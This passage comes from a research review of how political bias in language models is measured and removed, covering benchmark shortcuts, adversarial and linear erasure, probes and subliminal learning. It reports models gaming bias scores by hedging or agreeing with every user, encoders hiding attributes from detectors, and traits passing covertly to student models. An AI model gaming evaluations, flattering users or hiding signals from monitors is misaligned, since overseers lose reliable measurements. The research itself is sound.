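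The researchers name several limits. The most important is their reliance on anchors to define what counts as balanced. If the right-leaning anchors are milder than the left-leaning ones, the midpoint lies too far left, and the model learns to treat it as neutral. In an audit of possible anchor writers, the left and right answers differed enough to be useful in 97.6% of Gemini's pairs but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. The researchers have not tried anchors written by people. Their topics also come from American and Western politics, and their training covers only single exchanges, so it may miss bias that appears later in a conversation, after the user has revealed a political view.

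Some of the 50 pairs are also poor matches. One matches systemic racism, as the left-wing subject, with rugged individualism. If a model argues that individualism is good but declines to argue that racism is good, this would count as favouring the right under the judge's instructions, though few readers would interpret it that way.

### Two shortcuts to a good score

A model can do well on one of the two measures without treating the sides fairly, which is why the researchers use both.

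One shortcut is to answer every political request with caveats and a remark that the issue is complex. Both answers in a pair are then equally empty, so the sentiment judge has little to penalize. A test of tone or stated opinion would rate the model as neutral, and a classifier might also do no better than chance. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, comes close to this pattern. Its sentiment consistency of 48.6% is higher than that of any commercial model in the table, but its helpfulness consistency is only 24.4%.

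The other is to agree with every prompt. A model that argues enthusiastically for whatever the user proposes will pass a test of helpfulness, because it refuses neither side. Each text is easy to place politically, but the request determines which side it takes. In the guessing game, the model can meet the weak condition, if its left and right texts cancel out on average, and still fail the strong one.

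*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* predicts a low sentiment score for this second kind of model, because each answer is manipulative in favor of the side the prompt invited. That doesn't quite follow from how the judge works, since a model that argued equally hard in both directions would give symmetrical answers and could score high. However, the models closest to this pattern did not give symmetrical answers. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, scored 82.9% for helpfulness and 31.1% for sentiment.

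According to the researchers, training a model on either measure alone encourages a shortcut, which is hedging when only balance is rewarded and agreement when only helpfulness is rewarded.

Feedback from AI models can also reward agreement by accident. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Google's open model Gemma rank answers according to the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, then worked out which behaviours the rankings favoured. The principles discourage telling users what they want to hear, but the rankings slightly rewarded it. The researchers could see this because their reward gives each behaviour its own weight. After they added a penalty for this behaviour, Gemma's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, though some of the effect remained.

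### What an instruction can change

Instructing a model to be balanced takes much less effort than training it to be. Phan and colleagues tested this approach by giving Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%.

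Helpfulness fell partly because of how the researchers define it. Anthropic instructs Claude to end persuasive writing with opposing views, but the helpfulness judge takes points off for extensive counterargument. The researchers also call volunteering opposing views largely a matter of style. The 11.5-point rise in sentiment consistency is more relevant than the flat average for a tester who only wants to know whether text reveals a political side.

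Hoffmann and colleagues chose the opposite standard. In one of their test questions, a user endorses a policy and asks for arguments in its favour, and their rater still expects the answer to cover both sides. Their written instructions doubled PaLM 2's score, probably because a model can easily add a second side when told to. Phan and colleagues would count many of the same answers as unhelpful, so a model could improve on one of these tests and get worse on the other.

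An instruction may also fail to remove slant that a model has learned. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on deliberately slanted articles. In one version, each training prompt labeled the article's slant, for example as "strong progressive". The researchers hoped the model would associate slant with those labels and write without slant when given a label it had never seen, "UNBIASED".

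This partly worked. On Anthropic's paired prompts, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness with correct labels, 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. It had scored 82.0% before it was given any slanted articles, so the correct labels recovered less than half of the loss. Harris and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Claude models both wrote the articles and judged the results, which may have affected the scores.

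### Signals that show up across a pair

Most of the signals that remain in models' text are hard to see in a single answer because the reader has nothing to compare it with. In one example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 received a request to criticise Islam and a matching request for Christianity. It declined to attack Islam as a whole and instead offered criticism of particular laws and movements, but it wrote a critique of Christianity with ten numbered headings.

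Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they show that GPT-5.5 treated the two religions differently. A general rule against attacking religions could explain the first answer, and a general tendency to answer blunt questions could explain the second, but neither explains both. Unequal refusal is the easiest of these signals to recognise.

The answer on Christianity also attributes harm to the religion, its teachings and its authorities, while the one on Islam attributes it to some countries' laws and to extremist movements. A reader who saw only one answer might take its account as a plain description of the causes.

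Selective caveats work in a similar way. Both answers mention that believers differ, but the one on Islam does so repeatedly. Caveats are often accurate and useful, and a cautious model might add several to every answer, so only a comparison of the two answers shows whether the model is being selective.

The extra hedging that Amayuelas and colleagues found in passages against a position is a difference of this kind. It averaged 0.43 points on a five-point scale, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 by language, and appeared in all 11 models. A difference of that size is too small to notice in one passage. The hedging favors the left when the passage argues against environmental policies and the right when it argues against a voter ID law, so it isn't in itself a signal of either ideology.

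The two answers about cable news differed in emphasis and order, which are hard to judge from a single answer because every answer has to give some point more space and put some point last. If a model consistently ends its answers about one party's politicians with criticism and its answers about the other's with praise, the order becomes evidence of a political leaning.

Unequal standards of proof may be the least visible signal. Suppose one of a model's answers treats a single study as support for a left-wing claim, while another treats a single study as insufficient for a right-wing claim. The second answer looks like good scientific caution. The comparison is fair only if the evidence for both claims is equally strong, so a tester has to check the evidence as well as the wording.

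A classifier that receives one answer at a time has the same difficulty as a reader. From many labelled examples, it could learn some of these patterns, such as how often a model adds caveats when it writes about conservatives. But it would probably detect them more easily if it received both answers and were asked which side they favour. Phan and colleagues' judge compares both answers, but it returns only one score and one direction per pair, so the results don't show which of the 38 techniques the training removed and which it left.

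### What the reward does not score

A more detailed reward lets a developer target particular signals. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's principles into 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them in their experiments. Liberal and conservative argument are separate items. On a single left–right scale, an answer that develops both sides and one that develops neither would both fall in the middle. With two items, the first answer scores high on both and the second scores low on both, so the reward can distinguish balance from hedging.

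The researchers then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. For each training question, they selected the candidate answer with the highest total score and trained the model on it. The answers of all three models they tested moved steadily to the right as the weights changed, including on topics left out of training. The shift was about as large as the differences among existing models.

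A developer could use this method to find the weights at which a model's average lean is zero. That would meet the weak condition but not necessarily the strong one. The developer would need to repeat the check after other changes, because increasing the reward for helpfulness made some of the models' answers more liberal.

Gaebler and colleagues warn that training pressure may shift to any behaviour the items omit. For example, a model might learn to give both sides equal space but still introduce one side's statements with "noted" and the other's with "claimed". All of these rewards depend only on the text, so a model can earn them while keeping the political associations behind it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training leaves this partisan structure intact inside the model.

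## Signals that survive removal, inside the model and in its text

A developer might try to remove a model's political associations instead of rewarding neutral text. Researchers have tried similar removals with race, gender and age, and found that a detector can fail throughout training even though the information it was meant to detect is still there.

### An adversary at chance and a new classifier above it

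In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used a program called an encoder to turn tweets into lists of numbers. A classifier used those numbers to predict either whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, which the researchers had deleted, or whether it had mentioned another user. Neither task concerned the author's identity. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing the author's race, gender or age group would score 50%.

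The encoder's output still contained information about these attributes. A new classifier that received only this output correctly identified race, which the researchers inferred from dialect, 64.5% of the time after the emoji task and 71.5% after the mention task.

To remove each attribute, the researchers added an adversary, a second classifier trained alongside the encoder to predict that attribute. They trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0% on race in the emoji task. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it scored 56.0%.

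| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in all four cases. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

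A likely reason is that the encoder and the adversary change together. The encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, so it can keep the information in a form that the adversary hasn't yet learned to use. A new classifier can learn that form more easily because the encoder no longer changes. Rare words also seem to contribute. The tweets for which new classifiers consistently identified the author's race correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

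Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that nobody should trust the adversary's own score. The same warning applies to the GPT-2 experiment that used a political classifier in the reward, because it also trained the model to defeat one detector.

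### What later methods guarantee

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained the encoder to make the adversary unsure instead of wrong. A reliably wrong adversary still reveals the attribute. When the researchers penalised correct answers on two-class attributes, the adversary began to pick the opposite class, and a new classifier could still recover the right one.

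"Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification" proves that its method leaks nothing about the attribute under certain conditions, including that training settles on a stable solution and that the adversary predicts the attribute as well as any classifier could. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary did not meet the second condition, and a developer cannot check it directly. In tests on eight datasets, new classifiers trained to recover the attribute mostly came close to chance. For gender in one set of tweets, the new classifier was within 0.8 points of chance. For race in another, it still scored 58.2%, down from 81.2% without the adversary.

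*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, a removal method that doesn't use an adversary. It targets linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a list by a weight and add up the results. Such a classifier uses only one direction in the space of possible lists. The method trains one, deletes the direction it used, trains another on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than chance.

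Ravfogel and colleagues applied this removal method to lists of numbers that represent words, sorted by whether the words were associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still scored 85.0%. The researchers had expected this. They call information "guarded" only against a stated class of classifiers, and their method guards against linear ones.

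They also warn that information can be guarded across a whole dataset but not within part of it. For example, a classifier might fail to predict gender from the biographies of people in many professions but succeed on those of nurses alone. Similarly, a classifier might detect no political side in a chatbot's answers overall but detect one in its answers on abortion, if the pattern on abortion runs opposite to the pattern on other topics.

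*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single calculation. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same average list of numbers. Removing party therefore requires left and right texts to have the same average. The method rescales the numbers so that they vary equally and independently, deletes the directions in which the class averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. Of all edits of this general type that meet the guarantee, it changes the numbers least.

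Even for linear classifiers, "no better" refers here to the penalties that methods such as logistic regression minimise when they learn, not to the share of correct labels. Suppose that after the edit, one of the numbers is 0 for every right-leaning text, while for left-leaning texts it is +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression can't use the number to separate the two groups. But a rule that labels a text "left" when the number is above 0.5 correctly labels all the right-leaning texts and 75% of the left-leaning ones, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

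*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, a common measure of detection. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. In this example the AUC is 0.75, even though the class averages are equal.

### Removal from the model and removal from the text

All these methods change a model's internal representations and leave the text it processes unchanged. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, a classifier trained directly on the tweets predicted the writer's race correctly 83.9% of the time, regardless of how little information about race remained in the encoder. Similarly, erasing political information from a detector would stop that detector from working but would not make the politics of any text harder for another classifier to detect.

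A language model's internal numbers determine the text it writes, so removing political information from them can affect that text. If the numbers contained no information at all about a political side, text produced from them alone could not reveal one. *LEACE* describes a procedure that edits every layer, or processing stage, of a language model. But the edit is linear and later layers are not, so they could still use information it leaves behind. The developer also has to define the attribute with labelled examples, such as tweets from each party, and any political signal missing from those examples stays in the model.

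A model can also write text without a political signal even if it represents a lot of political information internally. It has to represent the difference between conservatives and liberals to explain how each group sees a bill, or to pass the ideological Turing test. Finding political information inside a model is therefore no evidence that its text fails Anthropic's aim.

### Partisan structure before and after alignment training

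*The Neutral Mask*, which Wendy Tam of Vanderbilt University published in June 2026, examines this gap between a model's internals and its text. It compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion adjustable settings. Meta made the Instruct version, an assistant, by training the base version on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones.

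In earlier work, Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the Instruct version and trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its text, to predict the author's party. At the 18th of the model's 32 layers, the AUC was 0.935, meaning the probe would score a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. A single cut-off would label a smaller share of tweets correctly, about 84%, judging from the averages and spreads that Tam reports and assuming each party's scores follow a bell curve.

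Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Some were about contested issues, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The probe scored each version's internal state, with positive scores on the Republican side.

| Score on the 84 prompts | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
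| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The range shrank more than fourfold and the standard deviation more than threefold. The text changed too. The base version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct version described the proposal. When given a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, the base version wrote as if it were the organisation, while the Instruct version listed the issues the organisation works on.

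The Instruct version's narrower range of scores is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Tam trained the probe only on that version. A direction fitted to one version may pick up unrelated variation in the other, which would make the base version's range look wider. Tam also warns that the base version's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic. The scores come from the models' internal states as they process the prompts, so they don't measure the answers. Tam describes the Instruct answers as neutral but does not run a text classifier on them.

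To find out what the scores consist of, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks each internal state down into a few recurring patterns, or features. This one had 32,768 features available and used 64 at a time. Tam inspected the features most closely linked to party by reading the 30 tweets that activated each one most strongly. Five had recognisable political content:

- attacks on President Biden
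- Republican opposition to Democratic policy
- crime and inflation
- progressive legislation
- social justice arguments about abortion and guns

Some of the five features were active in the base version on a few prompts, but in the Instruct version all five were at exactly zero on all 84 prompts. The Instruct version also used far fewer features overall, 244 compared with 706 in the base version.

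This inactivity is limited evidence, because the features were rarely active in the base version either. In that version, the social justice feature was active on six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast and buying a car, so it is not purely political. A political lean could also depend on features that Tam didn't identify as political.

Tam tested whether the features affect the text by adding them to the models' internal state during generation. When Tam added the feature for attacks on Biden, the base version produced text calling federal DEI programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version still produced a description of their aims. Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection between these features and the text.

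Two results suggest that the training weakened the connection but did not remove it. First, the added features changed how the Instruct version described DEI programmes. With the Biden feature, it wrote that they aim to respect the differences of all employees. With the progressive feature, it wrote about "historical and systemic barriers" and marginalised groups. Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing, but a reader could guess a side from this kind of difference. Second, in Tam's earlier work, pushing the Instruct version along the whole probe direction reversed its stance on some prompts. At the same strength, that push moves the score about eight times as far as the Biden feature does, so the single features may have been too weak.

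Further training on balanced data may also leave a lean in a model's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 copies of the Llama base model on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in mixtures ranging from all Democratic to all Republican. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy close to equal agreement with the two parties. But with direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, a balanced mixture left each copy near its original lean. The most partisan copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Meta used both methods for Llama 3.1, so a developer can't assume that balanced data will remove an existing lean.

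### Formal lists as a false political signal

The Instruct version's scores averaged 0.169, and almost all were positive. Taken literally, this puts the model on the Republican side, although Tam found no rightward lean in its answers. Tam divided the average into three parts:

| Part of the average score | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A constant that the autoencoder learned from the tweets | 0.114 | 68% |
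| The active features | 0.041 | 24% |
| What the autoencoder fails to reproduce | 0.013 | 8% |

The constant is the same for the abortion prompt as for the steak prompt, so it can't show how the model treats any particular subject. Tam attributes it to where congressional tweets fall on the scale. That explanation is incomplete, because tweets averaged −0.086 for Democrats and 0.080 for Republicans. The average of all tweets must lie between those figures, but 0.114 is above both. Whatever the explanation, zero on this scale is not a reliable neutral point for the prompts.

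The active features nearly cancel each other out. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score to the right by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it to the left by 0.191. A single feature accounts for 79% of the small remainder, and it was the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts.

The tweets that activate this feature most strongly cover topics as varied as the January 6 attack on the Capitol, Chinese military spending and fentanyl, but they share numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited statistics and the formal tone of an investigation. Tam counted 18 Republican tweets and 2 Democratic ones among them. The Instruct version also tends to write formal, numbered answers, so its style and format move its probe score to the right.

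This is a false political signal, because a left-wing assistant with the same formatting would have its score shifted to the right in the same way. The direction of the error also depends on the reference texts. When Sourati and colleagues had chatbots polish congressional texts, their classifiers labelled more of the writers as Democrats. A tester therefore can't correct for register by adding a fixed amount to every chatbot's score. A better check is to rewrite a numbered answer as ordinary paragraphs and see whether the score changes.

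Tam's findings come from one fairly small model, which Meta last updated in 2024. Developers train their models differently, so the same pattern may not appear in other models. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini because their developers don't publish the models' internal settings.

### Style that identifies the model

A classifier can also identify which model wrote a text, even if the text contains nothing political. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that learned from several models' answers to the same prompts and then identified the source of new answers with high accuracy. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses. For models trained as assistants, even the first few words of an answer were enough to guess its source better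 than chance.

Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, used a system in which several models assess political statements from different points of view. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeated the phrase "not verifiable as stated" so regularly that the phrase identified the model even without its name.

An observer who knows which model wrote a text can treat that model's reputation as political evidence. For example, two models might write equally bland advice about cooking a steak, even though earlier tests have shown that one leans left on policy and the other leans right. A classifier trained to separate their text could score almost 100% on the cooking advice just by recognising the words each model tends to use. An observer who knew the models' records could then label every text left or right.

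A developer can't prevent this by making individual answers more balanced, because the political information comes from the model's record. A tester who wants to know whether the text itself favours a side has to hold the model constant, for example by comparing one model's answers to users with different politics.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Style can also carry information that no reader would notice. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" copy of the same original model on those numbers. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal, although the numbers never mentioned animals. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original study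 found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model.

A model can also pass on a preference through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences that were negative about them. A student model trained on the paraphrases still developed a stronger preference for dolphins. Keyword searches and checks that the paraphrases were faithful did not reveal the preference.

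At least two studies have extended the effect to politics. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) instructed teachers to love a particular politician and trained each student on 10,000 number sequences. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. The researchers did not measure whether the student's other answers moved to the right, so the study does not show whether wider political views passed on too.

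Liu and colleagues come closer to ideology. Their teachers were Llama models trained to give either Democratic or Republican answers to survey questions. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary sets: commonsense puzzles, exam questions or school maths problems. The researchers trained smaller models on those answers, then put the political survey questions to them and calculated

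agreement score = D / (D + R)

where D is the number of answers that match the Democratic majority and R the number that match the Republican majority. Students of Democratic teachers scored higher than students of Republican ones in every combination of question set, student model and teacher training. This included students from the Qwen and OLMo families, which is notable because subliminal learning usually works best when teacher and student come from the same family. The gap varied widely between combinations, and the teachers had been given unusually clear leanings, so a typical chatbot might pass on much less.

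The effect also fails under many conditions. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none of it in a Ministral model, and a few of the animal preferences in Qwen moved the wrong way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that teachers instructed to have a preference passed it on in only one of four models, and that this method failed for biases as long as a phrase. An ideology is more complex than a favourite animal, so it may be harder for a teacher to pass on.

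The student's training method also matters. Van der Weijden and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added settings and leaves the original ones fixed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the effect is typically absent when training adjusts all of a model's settings, but that penalizing large changes can bring it back. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer when all settings could be adjusted, in models without assistant training. The disagreement is unresolved, and developers who train on another model's text can't yet tell in advance whether they are at risk.

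A standard detector can miss a real signal, as happened with the number sequences. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, which they regard as close to chance. But training on the panda teacher's numbers made the student more likely to name pandas, which would not have happened if the two kinds of sequence had been identical on average. The sources must therefore differ, and some classifier must be able to beat chance. If an AUC of 0.53 per sequence holds up on new data, it could add up to strong evidence over 10,000 sequences.

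Detectors are improving. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies hidden traits in training data and stops them from passing to the student model without harming its performance on the task. This method may flag data that earlier checks missed.

### What "undetectable" can mean

In the guessing game, no signal means a total variation distance of zero, so no classifier can do better than chance. A developer can sometimes guarantee this by design. If a system deletes everything a user has revealed about their politics before the model receives the question, two users who ask the same question will get answers from the same distribution, and no classifier can tell from an answer which user received it. No comparable design exists for text that must resemble left-wing and right-wing human writing equally, because the model has to choose some facts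 and some words.

A developer can only test a model's text against particular classifiers, so "undetectable" has to be relative to those classifiers, like "guarded" in the work of Ravfogel and colleagues. A meaningful claim specifies the classifiers, the questions, the number of texts each classifier received and the largest departure from chance consistent with the results, and it includes results for each topic. Following Elazar and Goldberg, the tester should train the classifiers after the developer has finished changing the model and test them on texts not used in that work.

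The choice of classifiers depends on who might receive the text. If a person will read one answer, a panel of human readers and several strong language models may be enough. If a company plans to train a model on a million answers, the tester should also train a student model on a sample and measure whether its politics change, because this could happen even if the human readers and language models detect no ideology in the text.

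A better classifier might still find a signal, whichever ones the tester picks. Text that passes now can also fail later, because published text stays available and anyone can test it again with a detector built after the model wrote it.

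## Conflicts between undetectability, accuracy and fairness

A text can reveal a political side even if every statement in it is true and the wording is plain. This happens when writers in one party state a fact more often than writers in the other, so accuracy can conflict with undetectability.

### When a true statement carries a political signal

Suppose 80% of Democratic texts on a subject affirm a certain true statement, and 40% of Republican texts do. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a text that affirms it should put the probability of a Democratic author at

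0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

Omitting the statement is also evidence of a party. It is missing from 20% of the Democratic texts and 60% of the Republican ones, so an omission makes a Republican author 75% likely. If the observer uses only this feature, every text is evidence for one party or the other, and no model can meet the strong condition. A model could still meet the weak condition, balance on average, by affirming the statement in about 61% of its answers. Users who received the other 39% would then miss a true statement because of how two American parties write.

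The cause of climate change is a real example of this conflict. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, as almost all climate scientists do. If the parties' texts affirmed this at the same rates, a text that did so would be 78% likely to have a Democratic author. NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* reports that when Gallup offered only two answers, human pollution or natural changes, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose pollution. Those rates give 76%. Both surveys measure beliefs, though, and politicians and columnists may differ more sharply than voters, or avoid the subject.

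A longer answer can offset the signal. If the model adds another true statement, one that Republicans affirm twice as often as Democrats do, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, provided they are independent. An answer about climate policy might do this naturally, because both parties can make accurate points about costs and benefits. But someone who asks only what is causing the warming does not need the second statement.

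The conflict arises only when the test compares the model's text with human writing. A model that gives every user the same accurate answer passes a test that compares its answers across users. With human writing, a tester could reduce the conflict by choosing reference texts by Democrats and Republicans who all accept the fact. The remaining differences would be in wording, emphasis and proposed remedies, which a model can balance without leaving out anything true.

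This solution has two drawbacks. First, the right-wing reference texts would come disproportionately from moderate Republicans, who are more likely than conservative ones to accept the fact. In Pew's survey, 31% of moderate and liberal Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity, compared with 14% of conservative Republicans. Second, the tester has to decide which statements are settled. Fact-checkers' verdicts are an obvious source, but *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) warns that studies based on them probably overstate partisan splits. In the 2022 US midterms, fact-checkers covered every rumour about improbable results but relatively few of those about voter suppression, which often rest on first-person accounts and are harder to disprove.

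### Truthfulness training and the left lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether rewarding truth alone makes a model favour the left. They trained reward models, which score answers during later training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The statements came from four collections, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and obvious everyday facts. They used each collection with three sizes of base model, for 12 combinations. Each resulting reward model scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

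In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. The researchers checked two possible explanations. One was political content in the training data, but this made up no more than about 2% of any collection, and they removed what they found before training. The other was style, which could have linked falsehood with the right if, for example, false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negations. If style were the cause, a simple model of short word sequences should have shown the same lean, but it did so clearly only for the everyday facts.

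The source of the lean is still unknown. The results by topic do not fit well with the idea that the models favoured left-leaning statements because more of them are true. The lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and the models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. On climate change, where the parties disagree widely about a fact, the lean did not differ significantly from the regression's baseline.

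The base models may instead have learned to associate left-leaning views with reliable sources, since Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training collection they examined. GPT-3.5 wrote the partisan statements, and its own slant may have affected how well it expressed each side. The experiment measured how reward models score existing statements, so it does not show that truthfulness training makes a chatbot's own text easier to classify politically.

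The effect of size has since appeared outside the United States. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting guide, to compare models with German parties, and found that larger models leaned further left. But larger models differ from smaller ones in more than truthfulness, so this does not show that truth is the cause.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, draws the much stronger conclusion that a model that is both honest and harmless must lean left. Hagendorff argues that developers make models harmless by training them to avoid hate speech and exclusion, which matches the left's moral priorities, while their guidelines omit values that conservatives stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hagendorff also argues that an honest model follows expert consensus,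 which the far right is more likely to reject on subjects such as climate and vaccines, and therefore objects to treating the lean as a defect.

The point about honesty applies to questions such as what is causing global warming, but not to whether a state should have the death penalty, because a model can describe both positions on that without saying anything false. The point about harmlessness depends on guidelines that developers could write differently. Hagendorff also traces the lean to later training, whereas Ceron and colleagues found that most of their models already held their stances before that stage. The argument does not show that a left lean is inevitable, though current methods may make one likely.

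### Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, go further and argue that no model can be fully neutral in any direction. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their philosophical case has four parts:

- Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares.
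- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also a position.
- Taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and its intent is hidden.

They also argue on technical grounds that models learn from human text and ratings, which contain biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer because it chooses words at random.

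Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think developers should approximate neutrality, and they propose ways to do so. This table lists their eight proposals and adds a last column on whether a classifier could still detect a political leaning.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Remaining signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Little, unless it refuses one side more often |
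| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | The choice of information |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Order, wording and emphasis |
| One answer | Output transparency | A label describes the answer's slant | The slant itself |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats users and comparable topics alike | Any lean that all the answers share |
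| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | The user's side |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The published biases |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants compete | Each model's slant |

None of these techniques guarantees undetectable text, and each has drawbacks. For example, refusal frustrates users and pluralism makes answers long. Pluralism can also mislead when one view is much better supported. In the researchers' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on 68.8% of questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the researchers had wanted direct answers. They say that fixed rules for choosing a technique work poorly for the question "Is climate change caused by human activity?"

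Their argument does not rule out the narrower aim of undetectability, which requires only that a text be about equally typical of left-wing and right-wing writing. A moderate text may express a position and still meet that requirement. An appeal to tolerance would be a signal only if one side made such appeals more often. An answer that helps the stronger side by leaving things as they are does not necessarily reveal its author's political views. Hidden intent doesn't matter, because the test uses only the text.

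The point about random word choice is more relevant, since the strong condition applies to almost every answer, but it makes the aim difficult rather than impossible. The argument does rule out text without any political position. A classifier trained to recognise left, centre and right could label a model's text "centre" every time, so a model that can't be identified as left or right can still be easy to identify as centrist.

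### The moving midpoint

The midpoint between two parties depends on the parties' positions. According to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high*, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats agreed in the early 2000s that human activity was the main cause of climate change. If more than half of each party affirms a statement, affirming it cannot make a writer more than 67% likely to belong to either party. With Gallup's 2026 figures, affirming the same statement makes a writer 76% likely to be a Democrat, although the evidence for the statement has not weakened.

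A party can also move the midpoint by changing what it asserts. In the first example, suppose the share of Republican texts that affirm the true statement falls from 40% to 20%. To stay balanced on average, the model would have to affirm it in 50% of its answers instead of 61%, including its answers to people who aren't Republicans.

The midpoint also differs between countries. An answer that supports tax-funded healthcare may sound left-wing in the United States but unremarkable in Britain, where the main right-wing party has long accepted it. A developer who serves both countries must either choose one country's midpoint or answer the same question differently in each.

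Even in one country and year, a single midpoint may not exist. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each from a list of 20. The main division in the answers was between liberals and conservatives, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. Many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. A text halfway between the parties on every issue would match few people's views.

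### Equal approval, equal treatment and disclosure

Each of the main alternatives to undetectability gives up the demand that text hide its political side, and asks for something else.

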